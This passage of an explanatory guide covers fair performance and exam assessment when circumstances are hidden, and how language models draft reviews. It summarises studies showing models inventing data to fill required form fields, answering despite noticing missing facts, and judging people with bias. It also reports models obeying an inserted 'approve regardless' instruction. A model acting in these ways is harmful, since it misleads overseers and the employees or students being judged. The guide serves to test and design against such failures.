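The order matters because the first two triggers can settle many cases without questioning the people assessed. If 40 pickers stop at the same moment, the cause is almost certainly the line, and asking each of them would waste everyone's time.

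A sharp drop in someone's results is a good sign of an unobserved circumstance, because ability seldom halves in a month, while people do fall ill and machines do fail. A student who usually gets 30 out of 35 and suddenly gets 18 should be asked about it before the mark goes into the gradebook. But luck also causes sharp drops. If a company with 500 employees checks every four weeks for results more than two standard deviations below each person's average, and luck follows a bell curve, it will get about 150 false alarms a year. It could reduce them by requiring a larger drop.

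This trigger also misses anyone whose circumstances don't change. A picker who has always had a faulty scanner, or a student who has always cared for a sick parent, shows no break. For equipment, the employer can compare people who have used the same scanner or station. For private circumstances, it can only give everyone a regular, safe opportunity to mention them.

When a new hire has a short record, the system should wait for more results instead of asking her questions, because nothing she says can reduce the effect of luck on her score. If the decision can't wait, someone should make it from other evidence, such as a sample of her work.

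The high-stakes trigger should apply even when nothing looks unusual. It is the only trigger in the table that can catch a hidden circumstance when the record looks ordinary, and it adds little work if the employer makes few high-stakes decisions.

### The cost of deferring too much

Sending every case to a person can leave too little time to review each one properly. Suppose a warehouse gets 400 flags a week and a supervisor has ten hours to review them. If the system defers on every flag, she has 90 seconds for each, which isn't enough to open the fault log. If the triggers pick out 60, she has ten minutes for each. The employer can let most of the other 340 go without a penalty.

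The warehouse should choose the 60 cases where the reviewer's view is most likely to change the decision. Shah and colleagues found that ranking cases this way improved decisions more than sending the reviewer the cases with the least certain predictions, at least when many cases were close to the point where the decision would change. When few were, choosing the cases closest to that point worked about as well. That simpler method is much easier to set up, and most employers should probably start with it.

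Deferring also moves the decision to someone with faults of their own. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that the person who receives a case may do worse than the model would have. Madras and colleagues recommend deferring less often on groups the decision-maker is biased against. An employer can also send the case to somebody else. If a supervisor believes only the pickers she likes, the employer can ask the site engineer whether the conveyor stopped.

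Questions can burden the people they are meant to protect. The output of an employee with a fluctuating illness will depart from its usual level several times a year, and each time the system will ask her to explain, while her healthy colleagues get no such questions. After her first explanation, HR could record that her output varies for an accepted reason, without naming it, and set a date to review the arrangement. The system can then widen the range it treats as normal for her and stop asking.

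## Getting a language model to act on missing information

An employer can define exactly when its software should stop and ask for missing information, but the rule has no effect if the language model drafting the review ignores it. Given a file and a template, a model will usually write a confident, finished review, whether the file covers twelve months of someone's work or only five.

### How often models stop or ask

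*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, mixed with others that did. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for the weight or pointed out what was missing, even if it answered part of the question.

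The models did well on famous unanswered questions but almost never abstained on one set of medical questions. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and they often made up the missing facts. An instruction in the prompt helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

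Those models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but newer ones still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people read 100 vague requests and thought at least 96% of them needed a clarifying question. The model Qwen3.5-27B asked one for about 2% when it wasn't told to ask. The people had some advantage because they saw each vague request beside its complete version, which made the missing information easy to spot.

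*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. On tasks that involved finding information, where users often left out something they wanted, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest had nothing to do with what the user wanted. So if an employer gets a model to ask more questions, most of the additional ones may be unhelpful.

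### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

When a model answers an unanswerable question, it may have failed to detect that information was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can often recognize internally that a problem has no solution, yet don't abstain.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models that answered solvable questions well abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary fact. For two open models, they also checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing fact. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned it in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%, so it answered more than half of the questions where it had mentioned the gap.

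Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to answer. The model reviews the information it has, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop there. They taught the models this format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for acting in line with their own judgement and penalise them for declining questions they could have answered.

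They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions, and with a plain instruction to check for missing information first:

| Method | DeepSeek noticed the gap | DeepSeek abstained | Qwen3-30B noticed the gap | Qwen3-30B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
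| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models stopped almost every time they detected a gap. But Qwen still missed 27% of the gaps, about as many as with the instruction alone. The training also made the models decline slightly too often. DeepSeek declined 7.6% of the questions that had enough information to answer, and its accuracy on all such questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

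Most employers rent a model and can't retrain it, so the instruction is the more useful result for them. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested an even simpler instruction, two sentences telling the model to answer if the information allows it and otherwise to abstain. This raised the success rate of another model, Qwen3-8B, on unanswerable questions from 47.8% to 78.7%, while its score on answerable ones fell only from 92.1% to 90.0%. Training on a single example raised the success rate on unanswerable questions further, to 85.9%. The example was a problem about the price of a payphone call that left out the rate for the first minutes. Li and Gu also led the earlier study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

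Neither study tested models on judging people. The questions came from mathematics, history, science and medicine, and many had gaps that were hard to overlook, such as a missing rate in a question about the price of a phone call. A performance file can look complete when it isn't. A model can calculate the support engineer's shortfall from her tickets and goal without knowing her leave dates, so if asked only whether it can answer, it would reasonably conclude that it can. It also needs to check whether the record covers the whole period and all the duties being judged.

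### What the form allows

Review templates often have required fields, such as a rating from 1 to 5. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how such fields affect a model's honesty. The study gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting.

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it could answer in ordinary prose. It invented one in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it chose that every time. The post and the question stayed the same, so the difference came from the format.

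A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood, typically "frustrated", on all 20 tickets, but never invented a quotation from the customer. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write that none was available, while the mood field accepted only a choice from a list. A required rating is much more like the mood field.

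Adding a "cannot assess" option takes little effort, but it doesn't work for every model. The nine open-weight models in Usman's test invented a reaction 60% to 100% of the time even when the option was available. When the field was required, telling the model not to guess the mood had no effect on four of the six models he tried. Behaviour also varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never invented anything about the customer. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that avoids inventing information on one form will also avoid it on the employer's own review template.

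Some models abstain too often when given the option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on prompts that state a scoring rule. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

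So these models responded to the words "I abstain" and hardly at all to the stakes. They also declined many questions they could have answered, since they got 35% to 61% right when they had to answer everything. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds all four would still have scored better by never answering. An employer that has worked out what a wrongful warning costs should therefore apply the cost rule in ordinary software rather than rely on the model to follow it from a prompt.

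### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A study of the Thai bar exam suggests that an employer could not catch bad drafts by checking whether several models reach the same verdict on a file if all the models lack the same fact.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) compared how three qualified examiners and a panel of AI models marked the same 15 essay answers. All of them received the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.77 among three leading models from different companies and 0.36 among the examiners. The models' agreement fell to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the model answer, which was still higher than the examiners' agreement with all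 the material.

Nearly all of the difference came from one question, where the rules don't specify how to mark a correct conclusion that leaves out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10 and the other two gave them 6 to 8, which doesn't mean that the examiners were careless. Without the strict examiner, the score would have been 0.76. None of the 26 models in the wider panel consistently took the strict view, although the rules allow it. The study covered only 15 answers, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger one.

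The result still matters to anyone who treats agreement between models as a sign that they had enough information. Removing the reference answer changed some marks by as much as 3.5 points out of 10, yet the models kept agreeing fairly well. If three models read the support engineer's file without her leave dates, they would probably all conclude that she fell short, and her manager could not learn about the leave from their agreement.

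Models also share mistakes when no information is missing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several AI judges with human ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns only probabilities and works quite differently from a chatbot. When Jev was confidently wrong on these criteria, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Most of the judges could choose "cannot assess", so having that option doesn't prevent shared mistakes.

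A model that can look things up has a better chance of finding missing information than a second model reading the same file. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that search for missing evidence before they reach a verdict, for example by querying a database. The survey's comparison found uneven gains, mostly on tests that weren't designed to reward finding evidence. Looking up leave dates is an obvious use in a performance review.

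### How models explain success and failure

When a file doesn't explain a poor result, a model writing the review may supply its own explanation. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations models choose. They wrote 400 short templates about someone succeeding or failing at work, school, sport and seven other settings, then varied the person's name, gender, nationality, race and religion to produce about 140,000 prompts. The model had to attribute the outcome to effort, ability, task difficulty or luck.

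Raj and colleagues added up the probabilities that a model gave to the two internal causes and subtracted those of the two external ones:

score = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

If a model gives 45% to low effort, 20% to low ability, 25% to a hard task and 10% to bad luck, the score is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A positive score means the model attributes a failure or success more to the person than to their circumstances.

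Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three models, mostly attributed both successes and failures to difficulty and luck, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B cited effort most and difficulty least. An employer that switches models could therefore change how its reviews explain a missed target, even with the same template. All three models chose internal causes more often when a prompt described two people who had both failed than when it described one person, which is a reason to draft each review separately.

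The explanations also changed with the person's identity. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but the detailed results are less consistent. For example, models often attributed the failures of French and German people to internal causes, and they gave Asian and Hispanic women more internal explanations than men from the same groups. A safer conclusion is that a name can change the explanation in ways that are hard to predict, which is one reason to keep personal details out of the file.

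The prompts gave no circumstances, so no explanation was right or wrong, and the models couldn't answer "I don't know." The benchmark therefore shows which explanations these three open models choose when they have to guess.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, compared models with human judgement on a benchmark of 7,639 questions about stories with a bad outcome. Each question asks whether one person's responsibility or blame is high, medium, low or absent. The benchmark includes only questions on which two psychology experts, answering independently, agreed. Grok-4.3, the best of 32 models, gave the same answer as the experts 58% of the time. Models were better at ranking the people in a story than at choosing the exact level. The level matters in a written review because "partly responsible" and "fully responsible" can lead to different ratings.

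Yu and colleagues also altered the internal signals of five small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, that correspond to five factors in human judgements of blame. They then checked whether the models' answers changed as psychological theory predicts. Signals for intention and duty had the most reliable effects, and the signal for controllability had the weakest. Controllability is whether the person had the practical means to prevent the outcome, which is the difference between a slow picker and a picker beside a stopped conveyor. Larger models may handle it better, and the method may have failed to isolate the signal, so the result is a reason to test for the problem but doesn't prove that models have it.

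A model may write the usual kind of document even when the file contains facts that call for a different one. One task in *KWBench* (2026) asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The file mentions earlier litigation and shows that the engineer alone understands certain systems. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan, with goals such as taking part in code reviews, and scored zero. The scoring mostly rewarded plans that would protect the employer in court, rather than fair ones. But one fault it penalised is also unfair to the engineer, who can't meet a goal about working with colleagues if they won't cooperate. This is only one task, but it suggests that giving a model the relevant facts isn't enough to make it use them.

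### A procedure for drafting a review

The research supports splitting the work into steps and writing the prose last. The parts of the procedure proposed below are based on evidence from other tasks, so an employer would have to test the whole procedure on its own reviews.

1. **List the evidence.** The model lists each item in the file with its source and dates, using no adjectives.
2. **Mark what it covers.** For each item, the model notes which weeks and which duties it covers, then compares these with the period under review and the employee's full job. Any stretch without data counts as unknown.
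3. **Separate observation from explanation.** "Signed €20,000 of sales from July to September" is an observation, while "lost motivation" is an explanation. The model may give an explanation only if it can point to an item that supports it. Otherwise it writes "reason unknown".
4. **Give a verdict on each goal, or "cannot assess".** If the model chooses "cannot assess", it has to name the missing fact.
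5. **Put questions to the manager.** The model writes a question for each missing fact, and the program adds a few standard questions that every manager gets.

Ordinary software should control the move from one step to the next. If step 4 returns "cannot assess" for a goal, the program doesn't request a rating for that goal until someone has answered the questions. This prevents the model from writing the paragraph despite having identified a gap, as Gu and colleagues' models often did.

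A review should give separate verdicts so that one gap in the information doesn't block all of them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when AI agents should hold back, treats withholding the problematic step and completing the rest as a valid response. A review can likewise assess someone's customer feedback while leaving the verdict on her sales goal open.

The manager has to be able to answer the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming assistants, points out that people can easily answer a general request for more details but that it gives the assistant little guidance, while a very technical question may ask for something they don't know. For a manager, "Is there any context we should consider?" is too general, and "What was her pipeline conversion rate, adjusted for seasonality?" is too technical.

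The standard questions are needed because models miss gaps in information. Even after special training, Qwen missed the gap in more than a quarter of the questions designed to have one. Asking every manager whether the employee's duties, hours, territory or equipment changed during the year takes a minute and doesn't depend on the model detecting a gap.

### A missed sales target

A saleswoman has a target of €600,000 for the year, or €150,000 a quarter. Her file contains her signed sales and a log of her first calls to new customers:

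| Quarter | Signed sales | First calls |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | €155,000 | 61 |
| April–June | €140,000 | 0 |
| July–September | €20,000 | 58 |
| October–December | €150,000 | 63 |
| **Year** | **€465,000** | **182** |

From April to June she was on a special assignment, training the sales staff of a company that her employer had bought. Nobody put this in the file. A model that goes straight to the prose might write:

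> She had a disappointing year, reaching only 78% of her sales target. After a solid start she lost momentum, and her sales collapsed in the third quarter. She needs to show more consistent effort and take more responsibility for her pipeline. Suggested rating: below expectations.

The percentage is right, but "lost momentum" and "more consistent effort" are explanations that the file contradicts, because she made almost as many first calls in the third quarter as in the good quarters.

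Under the procedure, the model would find in step 2 that the call log is empty for three months. It would record her sales goal as "cannot assess", with the reason "no information on her duties from April to June", and the program would send her manager these questions:

- The log shows no first calls from 1 April to 30 June. Was she doing other work then, and how much of her time did it take?
- How long does a deal usually take from first call to signature?
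- Who did the work on the deals that customers signed from April to June?
- Did anyone change her target during the year?
- Did her duties, hours, territory or equipment change at any other time?

None of them asks about her health or family. If she had been on sick leave, the manager could answer that she was on approved leave and give the dates.

Suppose the manager replies that she spent all her time on the assignment, that a deal takes about three months, that she had negotiated the spring deals herself before she left, and that nobody changed her target or anything else. The company then has at least three ways to correct the figure:

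| Correction | Sales counted | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all sales, reduce the target to nine months | €465,000 | €450,000 | 103% |
| Leave out April–June | €325,000 | €450,000 | 72% |
| Leave out July–September | €445,000 | €450,000 | 99% |

Keeping all her sales is too generous because it compares four quarters of sales with three quarters of target. Leaving out April–June doesn't account for the time a deal takes, and makes her look worse than the uncorrected figure did. Leaving out July–September is fairest because it shifts the excluded period by three months to allow for that time. A saleswoman needs the same correction after a long leave.

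With a choice of 72%, 99% or 103%, somebody could pick the result they wanted. The company should therefore set the rule in advance for all its sales staff, and ordinary software should do the calculation. The model only needs to put the result into words:

> From April to June she worked full-time on a special assignment, training the sales staff of the newly acquired company. Because deals take about three months, she had few ready to sign from July to September. In the other three quarters she signed €445,000 of sales against a target of €450,000 (99%). Her sales for the full year were €465,000 against a target of €600,000, which nobody adjusted for the assignment. Her work on the assignment cannot be assessed because the file contains no information about it. The person who led the assignment should comment on it before the manager chooses an overall rating.

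The last paragraph matters because it gives her credit for a quarter of her year's work. The poor draft blamed her for the assignment, and a draft that corrected only the sales figure would excuse her for it but still leave out what she did there.

The new draft is accurate only if the manager's answers are. If the assignment had taken half of the employee's time, half of the target for July to September would still apply. She would then have sold €465,000 against €525,000, or 89%, which could well mean a different rating. The program should keep the answers with the review, so that she can see and correct them before anyone decides her bonus.

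### Testing the procedure before using it

An employer can test the procedure on old reviews. It picks 50 files in which it knows that an assignment, a period of leave or an equipment fault affected the result, and deletes that fact from each. It then adds 50 files with nothing missing and runs all 100 through the program. Without the second group, a model like those in Moon's study could get a perfect score by choosing "cannot assess" every time.

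A question should count as a success only if it is about the deleted fact. By that standard, three-quarters of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* would have failed.

Suppose the program asks about the missing fact in 40 of the 50 incomplete files and asks a needless question in 5 of the 50 complete ones. If the company writes 1,000 reviews a year and 100 of the files have a gap, the program will miss about 20 of the gaps and ask needless questions about 90 employees. The standard questions should catch some of the 20. A manager with ten staff would get about one needless question a year, and whether that is acceptable depends on how long the questions take to answer.

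The employer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the template. In Usman's experiment, adding one required field changed GPT-5.5 from almost always reporting that it had no evidence to never doing so.

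## Asking people about their circumstances

A manager can usually explain a special assignment, but sometimes only the person assessed knows why a result was poor. A support engineer may have told nobody about the migraines that made her miss hours of work in May, and a student who takes an exam at home may be the only person who knows that her laptop froze. Asking them is the obvious remedy, but their answers can change how a language model judges the rest of their work, reveal things they wanted to keep private, or be untrue.

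### Telling a model about the person

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the writer, such as "The student has a learning disability designation." With that sentence, the comments contained more words like "great", "let's" and "simpler", and fewer like "reasoning" and "argument". Students described as English learners got more spelling and grammar corrections and less advice about evidence.

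Tan and colleagues found that when the prompt said a student had a learning disability, the 20 words most typical of comments for such students rose from 3.3% to 6.6% of the words in the comments, leaving out common words such as "the". They had picked those words because their frequency differed between the two sets of comments, so some increase was inevitable, but a doubling is large. They tested comments, not marks, and the models they used are now old. Some adaptation may also be welcome, since a student learning English might want help with grammar. But the models were responding to the label, and a dyslexic student whose essay lacks a counterargument still needs to be told that.

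Disclosure can also affect decisions. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five small models to choose between three job candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate had a disability, one did not, and one had answered "I do not want to answer." All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. One model's stated reason was that this candidate had built his career "without needing accommodations". Refusing to answer did not remove the disadvantage, and GPT-4o mini chose the candidate who refused even less often than the one who disclosed a disability. Because the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, a slight preference could decide every case, so the experiment shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

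*Justice in Judgment* (2025) found similar effects from status. Details of an author's institution and seniority changed the ratings that models gave to scientific papers and reversed some decisions to accept or reject them.

### What the writing gives away

Even without the label, a model may infer someone's background from the text. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o guess whether the writers of about 5,600 school essays were native English speakers. It was right about 82% of the time, but always guessing "native" would have done better, because 90% of the writers were native speakers.

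More worryingly, among essays where GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly, its scores differed more from human scores for non-native writers than for native ones, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. The gap disappeared among essays where it guessed wrongly or made no guess. But GPT-4o guessed and scored in separate sessions, so the study doesn't show that recognising a writer's background caused the gap. Unusual phrasing could make a writer's background easier to guess and the essay harder to score.

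The testing organisation ETS found a gap by race in a similar comparison, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*. GPT-4o gave 13,121 essays an average of 2.8 out of 6, while human raters gave them 3.7. Without being told the students' race, it marked Asian American students down by about a quarter of a point more than others.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether writing style affects the marks language models give. They wrote 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then produced versions of each with grammar mistakes, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two open models marked them out of 10, with instructions to ignore style. Informal language still lowered the essays' marks by 1.90 points with one model and 1.20 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Style made little difference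 in mathematics and programming. There were only 20 essays, and turning a formal argument into slang may also have weakened the argument, so the true penalty for style could be smaller.

A better design may avoid much of this. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system in which GPT-5-series models check a student's answer for particular features, such as a proposal for settling a conflict, and a statistical formula turns the results into a score. When they randomly altered 30% of the characters, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the system, and random typos are not the same as non-native phrasing. Still, a model that checks for specific features is probably less affected by style than one that gives an overall mark.

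These findings also apply to people's explanations of their circumstances, because those explanations are pieces of writing. A picker who types "scanner was broke all thurs" reports the same fact as a colleague who writes a polished paragraph about equipment reliability. If a model rates how convincing their explanations are, the colleague may score higher. A form that asks for dates and lost hours reduces that advantage.

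### Appeals for sympathy

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and had 14 models mark them out of 5. They give detailed results for four of the models on six sets of problems, which makes 24 comparisons for each kind of appeal:

| Appeal | Comparisons in which scores rose | Average rise in those comparisons |
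|---|---|---|
| Pity: the student worked under difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |
| Reciprocity: the student's effort deserves recognition | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency: the grader has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.6% |

Appeals to pity lowered the score in the other 17 comparisons. One likely reason is that the paper's example of such an appeal also admits that the solution may have limitations. So a student who honestly mentions in her answer that her laptop froze can't expect a higher mark for it, and might get a lower one. Combining two appeals raised one model's scores by up to 10.6%. Telling the model to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

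*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) examines a task closer to deciding whether to accept an excuse. Eight models used written rules to decide grade appeals, loan applications and emergency cases. Each case included either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length, and approval rates for the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

The models did much worse at judging evidence. When Chun and Elkins changed a fact in a way that should have reversed the decision, the models responded correctly 82% of the time overall, but only 44% and 55% in two grade-appeal scenarios that depended on what documents the student had. Seven of the eight models also followed an added instruction to approve the case regardless. An exams office that uses a model to decide on excuses should therefore worry more about misread documents and hidden instructions than about sad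 stories.

Ignoring hardship is also a problem. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT decided a war crimes appeal in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. Its decisions did not differ significantly, even when the prompt included an instruction to take sympathy into account. An employer who adds "be understanding about illness" to a prompt can't assume that the model will follow it, which is another reason to set allowances by a fixed rule.

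### Carry-over from one person to the next

When a teacher pastes one essay after another into the same chat, every earlier student's work stays in the model's input. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, compared this with grading each report without that history, using 50 graduate students' reports and the model Grok 4.1 Fast. The earlier reports and grades significantly shifted the later grades and changed the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, agreement between rankings with and without the history was 0.37 or 0.51, depending on the order of the reports. Agreement between repeated rounds of grading without history, on the full set of 180 reports, was 0.67 or higher.

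The study didn't test whether one student's note about a bereavement affects the next student's mark. But starting a new session for each student takes almost no effort and prevents any such effect.

If a model assesses a student's excuse and her essay in the same request, its judgement of one could also affect its judgement of the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar effect when a model scores several qualities of an essay at once, with a common impression influencing all the scores. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved this effect in an exploratory test.

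### Privacy, fear and the law

Keeping the employee's answer from the scoring model protects the score, but the employee may still worry about who else will read the answer. Someone with depression might reasonably prefer a poor rating to having her manager know. Kamruzzaman and Kim review research describing how employees weigh the risk of discrimination and stereotyping before they disclose a disability.

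In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act allows an employer to ask current employees questions likely to reveal a disability only if the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, accepts that an employer may require a doctor's note for sick leave if it requires one from everybody. The employer must keep medical information in separate, confidential files, so it shouldn't put the note in a folder that a review-drafting program can read.

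In the EU, the GDPR allows organisations to process health data only on certain grounds, such as meeting their obligations under employment law. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The term "health data" is broad. In Lindqvist (2003), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that it covered a statement that a woman had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. An entry such as "sick leave, 3–14 March" is therefore health data even without a diagnosis, so the scoring program should get only "unavailable, 3–14 March".

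Fear also affects what an employer can conclude from silence. Suppose 100 employees have an unusually poor month, 30 of them because of a hidden circumstance. If 40% of each group ignore the employer's question, 12 of the 40 silent employees have a hidden circumstance, or 30%, the same share as among all 100. If people with private reasons are more reluctant to answer and 18 of the 30 stay silent, the share rises to 18 of 46, or 39%. Silent employees are then more likely than the group as a whole to have a hidden circumstance, and an employer who treats their silence as an admission of poor work has drawn the wrong conclusion.

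### Asking or collecting more data

An employer could avoid awkward questions by recording more information automatically. This is a good idea for equipment, since a picker might rather have a log that proves her scanner failed than have to convince her supervisor.

Recording people is harder to justify than asking them. A webcam can show that an employee left her desk for 40 minutes, but not whether she felt sick, took a call from her father's nursing home or went shopping. Finding out would take even more intrusive data. Suppose 15 of a company's 500 employees have an unexplained drop in output each month. Asking would take a few minutes with each of those 15, while webcams would record all 500 employees all month.

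Monitoring does have the advantage of not depending on people's memory or honesty. Employers can reduce the memory problem by asking within a week or two, while people still remember the dates and any equipment logs still exist.

### A procedure for asking

The following procedure keeps what a person discloses apart from the judgement of her work:

1. Set the trigger in advance and ask everyone who meets it. If supervisors choose whom to ask, the people they like will get more chances to explain.
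2. Ask which dates were affected and how much working time the person lost. Don't ask for a diagnosis.
3. Send the answer to a named person in HR or the exams office who doesn't manage or teach the person.
4. Have the model score the work in a new session, without the answer. Check that file names and comments don't reveal it either, since "essay_medical_extension.docx" gives away a good deal.
5. Let a fixed rule, or the named person, apply the adjustment afterwards, so that nobody counts the same circumstance twice. The manager sees only the adjusted figure.
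6. If the person doesn't reply, record the reason as unknown. Before any serious penalty, ask again in another way.

Suppose a support engineer who has migraines closes 12 tickets in four weeks. Her goal is 4.6 a week, or about 18 in total, so she reaches 65% of it. When asked about her circumstances, she replies that she had about half her usual hours in two of the weeks. HR then counts three weeks of working time instead of four, which lowers the goal to about 14 and raises her result to 87%. The rest of the gap could easily be luck. Her manager learns that she had less time but doesn't learn about the migraines.

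*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a working system with some of these features. The system examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel on programs they had submitted. One model questioned each student in writing, another reviewed the code without seeing the exam, and a third marked the exam without direct access to the code. A fixed formula combined the two marks, giving the exam 75% of the weight. Students entitled to extra time got 19 minutes instead of 16. The system took their names from a list the course supplied, so they didn't have to mention their entitlement at the exam.

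If a student wrote that she was panicking or couldn't continue, the system would stop the exam without a grade and notify a teaching assistant, who could arrange another session. Complaining that a question was unfair would not stop the exam. No student triggered this rule in 546 sittings, so its value is unproven, and it can't help a student who panics without saying so.

### How much proof to require

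Some people will invent a circumstance. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper on sharing out scarce goods, gives two standards for proof. A test is complete if everyone who has the circumstance can pass it, and sound if nobody else can. Accepting a person's word is complete but not sound. Requiring a doctor's letter is sounder but less complete, because someone who spent two days in bed with a migraine may never have seen a doctor.

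Suppose 100 employees say that illness reduced their output, and 90 are telling the truth. Requiring a doctor's letter would stop 8 of the 10 false claims, but 20 of the honest employees couldn't get one. If rejecting a true claim does 10 units of harm and accepting a false one does 4, believing everyone does 10 × 4 = 40 units of harm. Requiring letters does 20 × 10 + 2 × 4 = 208, not counting the time spent at the doctor's. Requiring letters is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim is more than 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

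Self-certification, in which people confirm their own illness, is already normal for short absences. Employees in the UK can self-certify for up to seven days, after which their employer can ask for a "fit note" from a health professional. An employer could likewise accept an employee's own explanation for a week of poor work, and look more closely only if someone makes many such claims.

The proof should depend on what the answer would change:

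| What is at stake | Reasonable proof |
|---|---|
| An automatic reminder or private coaching | None |
| A monthly target or a first warning | The person's own statement, with dates |
| A second attempt at an exam | Her own statement the first time, a letter for repeated requests |
| Extra marks or a scarce university place | Confirmation from a school, doctor or other person who knows |
| Dismissal | The employer investigates; a missing letter is not enough to dismiss her |

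When someone does need a letter, it can be brief. *Certifying Priority* points out that a certificate can establish the relevant fact without revealing everything else about the person. For example, "unable to work from 3 to 14 March" is enough to correct a target.

Organisations can also choose remedies that give people little reason to lie. A student who lies about being ill benefits from two extra marks, but another exam gives her only more time to study. At Bar-Ilan, staff granted every request to sit an exam after the normal booking period.

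### Wording the questions

An exams office could put this form at the end of an online exam:

> Did anything outside your control reduce the time you had for this exam or make it harder to work?
>
> - Yes, a problem with equipment or the internet
> - Yes, an interruption or noise
> - Yes, I was unwell or had a personal emergency
> - No
> - I would rather not say
>
> If yes, when did it start and end, and about how many minutes did you lose? Please do not name a medical condition.
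>
> Only the exams office will read your answer. Your teacher and the software that marks your exam will not see it. You can add or change an answer until Friday.

The form mentions illness because a fixed scale may set different allowances for illness and noise. The extra days matter because a student may not be ready to explain a bad exam right after it.

An employer usually doesn't need to ask about illness at all. It could send this to the support engineer:

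> You closed 12 tickets from 4 to 31 May, compared with about 18 in a usual four weeks. We send these questions to everyone whose total falls by this much, and nobody has made a decision about yours.
>
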